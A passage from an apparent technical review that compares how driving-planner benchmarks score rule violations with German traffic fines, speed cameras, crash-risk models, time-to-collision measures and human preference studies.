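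In that first version, any moment too far from the lane's centreline counted as a violation. Under NAVSIM's extended score, a trajectory fails only if the centre of the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the nearest centreline for more than 2 continuous seconds. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS metrics*, documentation from an open-source driving software project, gives the same two thresholds. NAVSIM skips the test at junctions, where the centrelines on its maps often don't match the markings on the road.

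This is a 0-or-1 score with a minimum duration, like the speeding test in *BlurDriving*. It has several consequences:

- A car 0.6 metres off-centre for 2.1 seconds fails, and so does a car that straddles two lanes for the whole trajectory. Both lose the same 12.5 points out of 100.
- A car that drifts out for 1.9 seconds, returns for a tenth of a second and drifts out again passes.
- In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car that changes lane is more than 0.5 metres from both centrelines for 2.5 metres of sideways movement. It passes only if it covers them in 2 seconds or less, so a gentle lane change at 1 metre per second fails and a brisk one at 1.5 passes.
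- A car that settles in the middle of the wrong lane passes, because the test uses the nearest centreline. Another term in the score covers driving in the wrong direction.

The designers wanted to discourage cars from lingering between lanes and from starting a lane change without committing to it, and a time limit suits both aims. It also creates an incentive to change lanes quickly, a side effect that the comfort terms in the same average partly offset. Losing the lane-keeping points lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress points, so a planner can raise its score by straddling the line if doing so gains it more than 40% of the progress points.

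NAVSIM's score closely resembles that of an older benchmark, nuPlan, which scores individual metrics and combines them by scenario, by scenario type and overall. In nuPlan's score for simulated driving, speed-limit compliance is one of the averaged terms, so a planner can offset some speeding with more progress. It cannot offset an at-fault collision this way, because the collision term multiplies the score.

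PDM-Closed, the planner that won nuPlan's 2023 competition, avoids this trade. It generates several candidate trajectories and picks the best with a formula based on nuPlan's own weights. The formula omits the speed limit, but the candidates come from a car-following model that already keeps to it. PDM-Closed in effect treats the limit as a constraint on the search, while the benchmark treats it as a penalty.

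### A share of time steps for 25 rules

A controller that researchers at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, described in July 2026 offers a detailed look at step counts. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* tests it on 150 simulated scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic, each about 18.7 seconds long with ten steps a second. For each of 25 rules, the evaluator computes

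$$c = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{steps at which the rule applies and the car breaks it}}{\text{all steps}}\right)$$

This is 100% minus the percentage of instants in the drive with a violation. The researchers compared the controller with a replay of the human driver's recorded path and with two simpler planners. One reacts only to the route and the car ahead, and the other is modelled on PDM-Closed.

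On the 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller averaged 93.6%, the human replay 93.7%, and the two simpler planners 91.8% and 91.5%. The planners scored lower mostly because of a minority of scenes. They trailed the human replay by 1.9 and 2.2 points on average, but by medians of only 0.15 and 0.17 points.

The controller penalises breaches of important rules far more heavily than breaches of minor ones. When the researchers gave all its penalties the same weight, its score dropped from level with the human's to 0.91 points below it, which supports their claim that ordering the rules by importance helps.

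The compliance rate for the speed limit does not show how far over the limit a car went. The human complied at 99.50% of steps and the controller at 97.25%. In a scene of 18.7 seconds, that is a tenth of a second of speeding for the human and half a second for the controller. The evaluator marks a step as speeding once the car exceeds the limit by 0.8 m/s, or about 3 km/h, so the controller's compliance rate would be the same whether it spent that half second 4 km/h over the limit or 40.

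The breaches were also spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. The controller lost the most points on the speed limit and on two rules about leaving the road surface. It lost 4.8 points on average on these three rules in the half of the scenes where its path differed most from the human's, and none in the other half.

Some of the breaches may occur because the controller minimises a different quantity from the one the evaluator counts. The controller squares the size of each breach. Going 1 m/s over the limit for 2 seconds adds 20 units to its penalty, before weighting, and going 5 m/s over for 1 second adds 250, so the first has the lower penalty. The evaluator counts 20 steps for the first and 10 for the second, so the second scores better. Even the most important rules settle just below 100%, which the researchers attribute to the squared penalty because it adds very little for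 small violations. They accepted this because squaring made the optimisation more reliable.

Strict thresholds cause a different problem. The human driver complied with the rule on sideways clearance at only 55% of steps, and with the rule on following distance at 86%. The more likely cause of these low figures is the thresholds, which require 1.25 metres of clearance and a gap of 2.5 seconds. The paper mainly attributes them to the evaluator dividing by all steps instead of only those at which a rule applies, but dividing by more steps can't be the cause because it raises the compliance figure. A rule that marks 45% of ordinary human driving as a violation does little to show which passes were dangerous.

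The data needed for a better measure already exist. At every step the controller records how far its plan exceeds each of its own limits, scaled by a threshold. The researchers report the share of steps at which the plan exceeded each limit: 1.6% for speed, 2.5% for collision distance, 4.9% for the road edge and about 17% for staying near the planned route. An engineer could calculate the peak or integrated excess from the same log, although the controller's limits differ somewhat from the evaluator's rules.

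### One set of drives, two scores

Two of the evaluator's 25 rules measure how close the car stays to the path that the human took. A replay of the human's drive therefore scores 100% on both, regardless of how well the human drove, while the controller loses about 10 points on them. With all 25 rules weighted equally, the controller did worse than the human in 44 of the 150 scenes and better in 32, counting differences of less than half a point as ties. When the researchers scored the same drives on only the 16 safety and traffic rules, the order reversed, with the controller doing worse in 30 scenes and better in 34.

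The same two rules show how much a threshold count depends on whether deviations are concentrated or spread out. The planner modelled on PDM-Closed and the controller both strayed about 2.2 metres from the human's path on average, but the planner lost 32 points on these rules and the controller lost 10. The researchers explain that bursts of deviation cross a threshold more often than deviations spread evenly over the drive. One of the thresholds is 2.4 metres, so a car that stays 2.2 metres from the path throughout never breaks that rule, while a car that is on the path half the time and 4.4 metres away the other half breaks it at half of all steps.

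Changing the measure can leave the ranking of systems almost the same but alter the gaps between them. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes of about 150 metres, reports both the driving score and a success rate, which counts only routes driven without any infraction. *PlanT 2.0* notes that the severity of a failure has no effect on the success rate. Zimmerlin and colleagues list eight systems under both measures, and the order is the same except that two systems tie on success rate. Their own system beats the best earlier one by 84 to 64 on driving score, a ratio of about 1.3, and by 67% to 33% on success rate, a ratio of about 2.

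Rescoring finished drives can't show how a planner would behave if it were optimised for the other measure. Halder and colleagues' junction test changed the measure inside a single planner, but in only one scenario. The CARLA experiment covered far more driving and showed a clear effect on the score, but the researchers calculated the best stopping distance and wrote it into the software themselves. A system that learns by maximising the driving score might learn to stop at that distance on its own, as the theory of flat and shrinking penalties predicts, but the experiment did not test that.

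## How do traffic fines and speed cameras measure violations, and how do drivers respond?

Speed cameras have measured how far drivers exceed the limit for decades. A schedule turns that excess into a fine, and drivers who know the schedule can adjust their speed to it. Researchers have recorded how drivers behave on real roads, and these records are better evidence of how people respond to a measure than simulator scores are.

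### The German fine schedule

Germany sets its standard fines by regulation. The *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (2013), which the federal transport ministry issued and the government last amended in August 2026, lists these amounts for cars outside towns:

| Speed over the limit (km/h) | Fine | Driving ban |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | €20 | none |
| 11–15 | €40 | none |
| 16–20 | €60 | none |
| 21–25 | €100 | none |
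| 26–30 | €150 | none |
| 31–40 | €200 | none |
| 41–50 | €320 | 1 month |
| 51–60 | €480 | 1 month |
| 61–70 | €600 | 2 months |
| over 70 | €700 | 3 months |

A driver also gets one penalty point for going at least 21 km/h over the limit and two for at least 41 km/h over, according to the *Bußgeldkatalog*, a summary by the district authority Landkreis Verden. A second offence of at least 26 km/h over within a year usually brings a driving ban as well. The fines listed are for careless speeding, and those above €55 double if the driver sped on purpose.

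For a car, the fine depends on how far the driver exceeds the limit, not for how long. A driver who briefly reaches 120 km/h in a 100 zone as a camera takes the picture pays €60, and so does one who has driven at 120 for an hour. The fine rises in steps, so some additional speeding adds no penalty, as with the severity bands that Halder and colleagues use. Going from 20 to 21 km/h over the limit adds €40 and a penalty point, but going on to 25 adds nothing. Beyond 70 km/h over, the fine stops rising.

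Across the steps, however, the fine per km/h over the limit rises. At the top of each band, a driver pays €2 per km/h at 10 over, €4 at 25 over and about €8.60 at 70 over. This favours long, mild speeding. The driver described earlier, who has to gain 100 metres in a 50 km/h zone, can drive either 267 metres at 80 km/h or 933 metres at 56 km/h. The town fines for these speeds are €180 and €30. If there is on average one hidden camera every 10 kilometres, the expected fine is €4.80 at 80 km/h and €2.80 at 56 km/h.

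Fines for lorries and some other heavy vehicles also depend on how long the speeding lasts and how often it occurs. Outside towns, a lorry driver pays €30 for driving up to 10 km/h over the limit and €50 for 11 to 15 km/h over. If an excess of up to 15 km/h lasts more than 5 minutes, or occurs more than twice after the driver sets off, the fine is €140, the same as for 16 to 20 km/h over. A driver who is 1 km/h over for six minutes therefore pays nearly three times as much as one who is 15 km/h over for four minutes. Continuing beyond 5 minutes does not increase the fine further.

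A driver who breaks several rules in one act pays only the highest fine, though the authority may raise it. Xiao and colleagues treat rules of equal rank similarly.

### The tolerance

*Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) describes how the authority lowers speed camera readings on German motorways before it looks up the fine. The authority rounds the reading down to a whole number, subtracts 3% and rounds down again, so a reading of 140.6 km/h becomes 135. With a limit of 100, a driver measured at 124.9 km/h counts as 20 over, and one measured at 125 counts as 21 over.

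Police often ignored much more than that. In 86% of the camera sessions that Traxler and colleagues studied, they issued tickets only when the reduced speed was at least 116 km/h, so a driver measured at 119 km/h in a 100 km/h zone usually paid nothing.

Less accurate measurements call for a larger deduction from the measured speed. Police sometimes estimate a car's speed by following it. Haufe's *Geschwindigkeitsrückrechnung*, a legal commentary, cites a court that found 300 metres too short a distance for this, and argues that even a 20% deduction cannot make up for the inaccuracy when the distance is 250 metres.

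### Do drivers aim for the steps?

Stepped fines give drivers who want to speed a reason to stay just below a step. Traxler and colleagues looked for this behavior in 154,970 speeding tickets from motorway stretches in North Rhine-Westphalia with a 100 km/h limit. Police issued the tickets in 2005 and 2006 and between January 2009 and March 2010, after measuring the speeds of about 6 million vehicles with mobile cameras. The fines were lower than today's, but the steps were at the same speeds.

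The researchers counted the tickets at each speed and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many there would have been without steps. Bunching is the difference between this estimate and the actual number of tickets at and just below each step.

- At the step at 25 km/h over the limit, they found bunching of 36%.
- At the step at 30 over, they found 42%.
- At 20 over, the estimate was positive but imprecise.
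- At 40 over and above, they found none.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it is because each one divides the extra tickets at two or three neighbouring speeds by the number expected at a single speed. Across all those speeds, there were about 18% more tickets than expected at the first step and 14% more at the second.

Tickets leave out everyone driving below the speed at which police start to enforce, so Traxler and colleagues also examined about 290,000 speeds from monitoring equipment on single-lane roads, again with a limit of 100 km/h. They found no bunching at the limit itself. Bunching was 17% at the step 15 km/h over the limit and 5% at the step 10 km/h over, though the 5% could be chance.

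The researchers found no drop in the number of drivers just above each step, as there would have been if every driver had slowed by 1 or 2 km/h to save money. This is partly because drivers can't hit a target speed exactly. European rules allow a speedometer to show up to 13% more than the true speed, and many drivers don't know how much the authority will subtract. In a survey of about 1,000 people, most knew where the steps were and 93% knew that a tolerance exists, but only about a third of those knew how it works. Some drivers probably also thought a camera so unlikely that the fines didn't matter to them.

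Among survey respondents who admitted speeding, 85% said they would drive slightly below a step in the fine schedule. Their stated plans were far more consistent than actual speeds on the road.

Drivers responded more visibly to the size of the fines. In February 2009, the government raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit, for example from €63.50 to €93.50 for 21 to 25 km/h over. The average share of vehicles ticketed for driving more than 20 km/h over then fell from 3.0% to 2.3%. Traxler and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared sessions at similar times and in similar weather, but they had no unaffected group of drivers for comparison, so something else may have contributed.

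A higher chance of being caught seems to reduce speeding about as much as the reform did. The researchers estimated how likely a speed check was at each time and place. Where checks were least likely, 1.41% of vehicles were more than 20 km/h over the limit, compared with 1.09% where they were most likely. That is 23% lower, the same as the drop after the reform. This comparison is also uncertain, because police choose where and when to check, and the places they choose may differ in other ways.

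### One camera or two

A fixed camera measures a car's speed at one point. Average-speed control, also called section control, uses two cameras to record when a car enters and leaves a stretch of road, then divides the distance by the time. European Commission (2018) lists both methods alongside roadside checks and police patrols.

Each method misses different drives. Suppose a 4-kilometre stretch of road has a limit of 80 km/h, a fixed camera halfway along it and, for comparison, a pair of cameras at the two ends. The table ignores the time spent speeding up and slowing down.

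| Drive | Speed at the fixed camera (km/h) | Average speed (km/h) | Integrated excess (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h throughout | 90 | 90 | 444 |
| 100 km/h, but 80 for 300 m around the fixed camera | 80 | 98.2 | 740 |
| 120 km/h for the first kilometre, then 72 | 72 | 80 | 333 |
| 100 km/h, with a 36-second stop near the end | 100 | 80 | 800 |
| 80 km/h, but 120 for 5 seconds at the fixed camera | 120 | 81.1 | 56 |

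The fixed camera misses the second drive because the driver brakes for it, and misses the third because the driver has already slowed down. It also gives the worst reading to the last drive, which has by far the smallest integrated excess. The pair of cameras catches the second drive but misses the third and fourth, because time spent below the limit cancels time spent above it. The 1.1 km/h excess it records for the last drive would fall within the tolerance.

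Under average-speed control, a driver who speeds can avoid a fine only by slowing down enough to lose all the time gained. To average no more than 80 km/h over the 4 kilometres, a car has to take at least 3 minutes, the same as a car that drives at the limit throughout. With a fixed camera, a driver who speeds and brakes only for the camera arrives more than half a minute earlier.

### Crashes and braking for cameras

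Average-speed control, or section control, also seems to prevent more crashes than ordinary speed cameras. *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* (Høye, 2014) combined 63 estimates from 15 studies of speed cameras with five estimates from four studies of section control. Cameras reduced crashes by about 20%, and the effect weakened with distance from the camera. Section control reduced crashes by 30%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone by 56%.

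The advantage of section control over speed cameras in reducing serious crashes depends on which review of cameras is used for comparison. SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, a page from the Dutch road safety institute, compares the 56% reduction from section control with a 21% reduction from cameras. But the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement* cites a 2012 review in which most studies found that cameras reduced such crashes by 30% to 40%. Høye's own figure for fatal crashes at cameras is 51%, but she warns that it may be too high, because authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and crash numbers there often fall anyway.

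The 56% figure is based on very few studies. Medical Xpress' *Section speed control reduces the number of killed and severely injured* (2015) reports a consistent result from an evaluation of 14 Norwegian sites, where the number of people killed or severely injured fell by half. Eight of the sites already had fixed cameras, so any improvement there was in addition to what those cameras had achieved.

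Researchers call braking before a camera and accelerating after it kangaroo driving. Høye found that drivers do this but found no harmful effect on speeds or crashes. But the evidence on how drivers' speeds change along the road is limited. Of the 94 studies that Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed*, only 12 measured speed continuously. Almost all the others measured it at particular spots, so they could miss a driver who speeds up between those spots.

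Speeds under section control also become more uniform. In two Italian studies that Amancio and colleagues list, mean speeds fell by about a tenth, and the spread of speeds (standard deviation) fell by 26% and 33%. In the study with the 26% fall, the speed that 85% of cars stayed below dropped by 14%, which suggests that the fastest drivers slowed down most. For speed cameras in general, the 2012 review in the New Zealand summary found that the share of vehicles speeding mostly fell by 10% to 35%.

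### Following too closely

German law requires drivers to leave enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. According to BGN, a German accident insurer, the usual rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres, so 60 metres at 120 km/h. Above 80 km/h, the fine depends on how many tenths of that distance the driver leaves. At 120 km/h, the fine bands in the *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* work out as follows.

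| Distance at 120 km/h | Time gap (s) | Fine | Driving ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m or more, but too close | 0.90 or more | €35 | none |
| 24 to under 30 m | 0.72–0.90 | €75 | none |
| 18 to under 24 m | 0.54–0.72 | €100 | none |
| 12 to under 18 m | 0.36–0.54 | €160 | 1 month |
| 6 to under 12 m | 0.18–0.36 | €240 | 2 months |
| under 6 m | under 0.18 | €320 | 3 months |

Because the distances are shares of the speedometer reading, each band covers the same time gaps at any speed. This measure gives drivers no reason to speed up, unlike the clearance rule, under which a very close pass scored better at a higher speed. The penalties also increase in steps with speed. The fine for leaving a 14-metre gap is €160 at 100 km/h, and at 101 km/h the driver is also banned from driving for a month.

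Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a German legal commentary, says that a driver who follows too closely is at fault only if the shortfall is more than temporary, and cites rulings that go back to the Federal Court of Justice in 1969. The gap may shrink briefly because the driver ahead suddenly brakes or changes lane. Courts disagree about how long the shortfall must last. One line of rulings requires proof of it over 150 to 200 metres, which takes 4.5 to 6 seconds at 120 km/h. The higher regional court in Hamm asked for at least 3 seconds or 140 metres.

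The fine rises in bands with the size of the violation, but only once the violation has lasted a minimum time. Under the Hamm test, driving 5 metres behind another car for 2.5 seconds at 120 km/h brings no fine, because the car covers only 83 metres, while 3 seconds at 29 metres costs €75. The minimum makes sense for deciding blame, because a driver often can't prevent a gap from closing for a moment, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a 5-metre gap at that speed is dangerous whoever caused it. A planner that ignored the first 3 seconds would also have no reason to start widening the gap at once.

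### From drivers to planners

The size of a fine can't serve directly as a weight in a planner, because a driver discounts the fine by the chance of paying it, while a planner scores every sampled moment of its trajectory. For a driver who cares only about money, a €100 fine with a 1% chance of being caught has an expected cost of €1, but a planner would count the full 100 every time.

The bunching figures probably understate how closely a planner would follow a stepped score. Many drivers don't settle just below a step because they misjudge their speed or the tolerance, or don't expect a camera, and a planner has none of these problems. If speed limits slowed it down and its score had the German steps and tolerance, it would often choose 124.9 km/h in a 100 km/h zone.

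The main argument for stepped fines is that they are easier for drivers to understand. Traxler and colleagues point out that a fine should in theory rise smoothly with the harm, but that drivers may not understand such a schedule. They estimate that a smooth schedule would be better only if no more than 12% of drivers stopped paying attention to the fines after the change. A computer can follow a smooth formula as easily as a stepped one, so an engineer who copies the legal steps into software gets the jumps between them without the benefit of simplicity.

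Average-speed control may transfer badly to planners for a similar reason. People gain little from speeding for one kilometre and then driving slowly for three, since they arrive no earlier. A planner might gain if another rule in its score rewards a burst of speed, for example because it shortens an overtaking manoeuvre. It could then calculate how much to slow down afterwards to bring the average back to 80.

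## Which measures match danger and human judgement?

Average-speed control treats a drive at 120 km/h for one kilometre and 72 km/h for the next three the same as a drive at a steady 80 km/h, but the uneven drive is probably more dangerous. Whether a measure ranks two drives correctly depends on whether the standard is the harm a violation is likely to cause, how acceptable people find it, or what the law forbids. These standards can rank the same drives differently. The evidence on harm is strongest for speed.

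### Speed and crashes

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed in 1981 that the number of crashes on a road changes with a power of the average traffic speed. If the average speed changes from $V_0$ to $V_1$, the number of crashes changes from $Y_0$ to

$$Y_1 = Y_0\left(\frac{V_1}{V_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

According to *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* (2010), $\alpha$ is 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all crashes with injuries. An increase from 50 to 55 km/h would thus mean 21% more injury crashes and 46% more fatal ones. Deaths rise a little faster than fatal crashes because each fatal crash kills more people at higher speeds.

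One weakness of this formula is that a 25% cut in speed has the same effect at any starting speed. Elvik (2013), in *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model*, points out that going from 100 to 75 km/h would then reduce fatal crashes by the same percentage as going from 20 to 15. That is implausible, because few crashes at 20 km/h kill anyone. He compared the power formula with an exponential one, in which the effect depends on the difference in speed:

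$$Y_1 = Y_0\,e^{\beta (V_1 - V_0)}$$

Elvik grouped 526 estimates from 115 studies by starting speed. The power and exponential models both fit the grouped data extremely well, which he attributes partly to the grouping. The exponential model fit better for injury crashes, and the two fit about equally well for fatal crashes. SWOV also prefers the exponential model. A single exponent is not enough for the power model, because SWOV's table gives fatal crashes an exponent of 4.1 in one traffic environment and 2.6 in the other. Elvik reports lower exponents on urban roads than on rural roads and motorways.

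Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, repeated the analysis with studies using data from after 2000. They included only cases where an authority had changed a speed limit or its enforcement, so that the road stayed the same. The estimated effects were larger than before. The coefficient $\beta$ was slightly above 0.08 per km/h for deaths and slightly above 0.06 for injury crashes, compared with 0.034 for injury crashes in Elvik's earlier work.

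The exact exponents are uncertain. For deaths, a weighted average of the individual estimates gives 4.4, while the curves fitted to grouped data give 5.5 to 6.7. The highest estimates come from the fastest roads, and together they imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues call this implausible and also report results without those roads.

### How much worse is 30 over than 5 over?

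The table applies four of these estimates to a car in a 50 km/h zone. The extra risk is per kilometre, because traffic covers the same stretch of road whatever its speed. A metric that adds up seconds needs the risk per second, which rises more with speed because a faster car covers more road each second.

| Estimate | Extra risk per km at 55 | Extra risk per km at 80 | Ratio per km | Ratio per second |
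|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, $\alpha=2$ | 21% | 156% | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| Fatal crashes, $\alpha=4$ | 46% | 555% | 12.0 | 17.4 |
| Injury crashes, $\beta=0.06$ | 35% | 505% | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| Deaths, $\beta=0.08$ | 49% | 1,002% | 20.4 | 29.6 |

Duration counts a second at 30 km/h over the speed limit the same as a second at 5 km/h over. Integrated excess counts it 6 times as much, and integrated squared excess 36 times. All four crash estimates fall between 6 and 36 times, so they support a convex penalty less steep than the square.

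The exponential also differs from the square just above the limit. For small excesses, $e^{\beta x}-1$ is close to $\beta x + \beta^2x^2/2$, a linear penalty plus a squared one. The combined penalty has the same form, which corrected the squared score's tendency to barely penalise small breaches. With $\beta = 0.08$, the first km/h over the limit raises the risk of death per kilometre by about 8%.

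We can use the same estimates to score the four drives from earlier. The figures below express each drive's extra risk as the number of additional metres driven at 50 km/h that would add the same risk.

| Drive | Injury crashes, $\alpha=2$ | Fatal crashes, $\alpha=4$ | Injury crashes, $\beta=0.06$ | Deaths, $\beta=0.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 s at 80) | 69 | 247 | 224 | 445 |
| B (10 s at 55) | 32 | 71 | 53 | 75 |
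| C (40 s at 52) | 47 | 98 | 74 | 100 |
| D (five 1 s bursts at 58) | 28 | 65 | 50 | 72 |

Every column ranks the drives D, B, C, A from best to worst, although D and B are close. Duration ranks A best, and peak ranks D behind both B and C. Plain integrated excess ranks D best but wrongly puts A ahead of C. Raising the excess to any power between about 1.11 and 1.47 before integrating reproduces the whole order.

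The mild plan is also safer for the driver who has to gain 100 metres in a minute. The burst at 80 km/h adds between 1.8 and 4.6 times as much risk as the minute at 56 km/h, depending on the estimate. The car that averages 80 km/h by driving at 120 and then 72 is expected to have 1.2 times as many injury crashes as a car at a steady 80 if $\alpha=2$, and 3.2 times as many if $\beta=0.06$.

### Single cars and short bursts

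These curves describe the average speed of traffic, but a planner controls one car. Elvik and colleagues conclude that a driver's own speed is related to that driver's accident rate in the same way as for traffic as a whole. This makes sense with the exponential formula, because if each driver's risk follows the curve and everyone slows by 5 km/h, the total risk falls by the same percentage as each driver's.

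The match no longer holds if some drivers slow more than others. Suppose half the cars on a road travel at 90 km/h and half at 110, and the true coefficient for each driver is 0.06. If enforcement slows only the faster half, to 100, the average speed falls by 5 km/h but crashes fall by 35%. A researcher using only the averages would calculate a coefficient of 0.085. Section control seems to slow the fastest drivers most, so estimates based on enforcement may be somewhat too high for a single car.

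The step from 50 to 80 km/h is also much larger than the speed changes used to make the estimates. In Elvik's data on injury crashes, the average speed on roads that started between 100 and 110 km/h fell from 103.0 to 100.6 km/h. He obtained the curve over a wide range of speeds by chaining together steps of 10 km/h.

The danger of brief bursts of speeding is even harder to judge. The table for the four drives assumes that risk builds up metre by metre, so that 44 metres at 80 km/h add the same amount wherever they occur. Crash counts for a whole road can't test this, because they combine speeding on an empty straight with speeding past a school gate. They also can't show whether accelerating and braking five times, as D does, adds further danger. D's narrow lead over B is therefore not very reliable. A's last place is more reliable, because A scores at least 1.4 times as high as any other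 drive in every column.

### Time to collision

The distance to another vehicle is a poor measure of danger on its own. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) note in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* that a short gap to a stationary vehicle can be safe. One common alternative is the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept moving as they are now. For a car behind a slower vehicle, if both hold their speed, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed, so a car 20 metres behind a lorry and 5 m/s faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

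In 2001, Minderhoud and Bovy proposed two ways to score a whole drive using time to collision. Let $\mathrm{TTC}(t)$ be the time to collision at time $t$, and let $\mathrm{TTC}^*$ be a threshold below which the situation counts as critical.

$$\mathrm{TET} = \int_0^T [\mathrm{TTC}(t) \le \mathrm{TTC}^*]\,dt \qquad \mathrm{TIT} = \int_0^T \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{TTC}^* - \mathrm{TTC}(t)\big)\,dt$$

The time exposed (TET) is the duration of the violation, and the time integrated (TIT) is the integrated excess, where the excess is how many seconds the time to collision falls short of the threshold. TET and TIT therefore have the same strengths and weaknesses as duration and integrated excess. Suppose one driver keeps a time to collision of 3.5 seconds for 6 seconds, and another is at 1 second for 1 second.

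| Measure | 3.5 s, for 6 s | 1 s, for 1 s | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TET, threshold 4 s | 6 | 1 | second driver |
| TIT, threshold 4 s | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Squared shortfall, threshold 4 s | 1.5 | 9 | first driver |
| TET or TIT, threshold 2 s | 0 | 1 | first driver |

If drivers need about 1 second to react, the second driver would start braking at the moment of impact, while the first would have 2.5 seconds left. The first driver is therefore safer, but neither TET nor TIT shows this with a threshold of 4 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 2 seconds gives the right order, but then any driver who stays above 2 seconds scores zero. Kurenkov and colleagues found suggested thresholds between 1.5 and 4 seconds in the literature and chose 2 to flag only the most critical situations.

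Time to collision also leaves out how hard the impact would be. A car closing at 5 m/s and one closing at 20 m/s can both be 2 seconds from a collision, but the second would hit at up to four times the speed. If two cars drive at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite however close they are. A driver 5 metres behind another car, with both travelling at 120 km/h, would score zero on TET and TIT, but the German fine schedule puts this in its worst band. A planner therefore needs a rule on following distance as well.

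This kind of reasoning supports TET and TIT more than crash counts do. Kurenkov and colleagues applied the 2-second threshold to four collections of recorded traffic. It flagged 0.42% of road users in the training part of Argoverse 2, 0.05% in Lyft's, and almost none in nuPlan and DeepUrban. They compared the collections with one another, not with crash records, so the figures can't show whether drivers with more critical seconds crash more often. Measurement errors may also matter at such low rates. Some speeds in the Lyft data are close to 100 m/s (360 km/h). A test as strong as the one for speed would need crash counts from roads where drivers' exposure to short times to collision had changed.

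### Leaving the lane

Kurenkov and colleagues also measured how far vehicles crossed solid lines, which German law forbids. The median was 20 to 24 centimetres in three of the collections and 11 centimetres in DeepUrban, a set of drone recordings. Without crash records for these crossings, the data can't show whether depth, duration or oncoming traffic matters most, though the geometry gives some guidance.

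Suppose lanes are 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide. A car in the middle of its lane has 85 centimetres between its side and the line. If an oncoming car crosses the line by 20 centimetres, the two pass with 65 centimetres to spare, and if it crosses by a metre, they collide. The depth of the intrusion therefore matters mainly according to whether it exceeds 85 centimetres, though a narrower gap also leaves less room for error. Beyond that depth, the risk depends on whether a vehicle is coming or, if the driver can't see far enough ahead to know, on how long the car stays over the line.

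A measure based only on the car's position relative to the line can't reflect the danger from other vehicles. Chang and colleagues score driving on the wrong side of the road by adding up, over all time steps, the area of the car that is on the wrong side. The score combines depth and duration, but it is the same on an empty road as in front of a lorry. That works if other rules, such as those on collisions and time to collision, deal with the vehicles the planner can see, so that the lane rule has to cover only the vehicles the planner can't see.

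### The Reasonable Crowd

The second standard is what people find acceptable. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether rule scores can predict it. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them. They paid 65 people to watch pairs of videos and pick the more reasonable drive. Each annotator had driven at least 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test with easy pairs. Together they made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs.

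Helou and colleagues then scored every drive on 14 rules, which experts had ranked in a rulebook without seeing the data. They used a statistical model to give each drive one score from all its comparisons. From these scores, they worked out which drive in each pair the crowd preferred overall, and checked how often each method picked that drive.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Median annotator | 84.1% |
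| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the scores) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for pairs it can't rank | 78.4% |
| Single decision tree | 76.4% |

The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs. On the others, it agreed with the crowd 78.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It had not learned from the data, but it did nearly as well as models that had.

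Much of the disagreement reflects differences among the annotators. When they split 60 to 40 or closer, the rulebook with the decision tree matched the majority in 57% of pairs. When at least nine in ten agreed, it matched them in 87%. The remaining 13% are more informative, because there the rules contradict a clear preference. Helou and colleagues describe several cases of this kind:

- In one scenario, a car changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians on the pavement, and in the other drive it passed them too closely by the rule's standard. None of the 14 annotators preferred the lane change. The researchers concluded that the required distance may be too large.
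- In another, one car passed closer to pedestrians on the road, and the other passed much faster. The rule scored the first as worse, although its required distance already grows with speed. Of 34 annotators, 33 preferred the first.
- In a third, a car went slightly onto the wrong side of the road, while the alternative passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranks the wrong-side rule higher, but all 14 annotators preferred the small breach of it.

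The second case is relevant to the cyclist example, where passing faster can lower a clearance score. People seem to give the speed of a close pass more weight than the metric did. The third case supports adding a tolerance or a severity band to high-ranked rules. Helou and colleagues suggest learning such a threshold from the data.

High overall agreement with annotators doesn't make a measure safe. In one pair, a car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The random forest and the logistic regression both chose hitting the pedestrian, even though the random forest had the highest overall accuracy of the methods in the table. The rulebook chose the collision with the vehicle because it ranks pedestrian collisions as the most serious.

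The data provide little evidence about speed metrics. Helou and colleagues warn that people struggle to judge speed and comfort from a simulation, and the scenes did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

### Peak or sum, tested on preferences

Chang and colleagues tested their two clearance scores against the same preferences. Their rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.97% of pairs when it used the largest shortfall and on 80.92% when it used the sum of all shortfalls. Only six preferences changed between the two.

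The choice between peak and sum may still matter despite this near-tie. It affects a comparison only if the higher-ranked rules have not already decided it and the peak and sum clearance scores disagree. The pairs were not designed to separate a brief, deep shortfall from a long, shallow one, so finding out which one people mind more would require showing them pairs that do.

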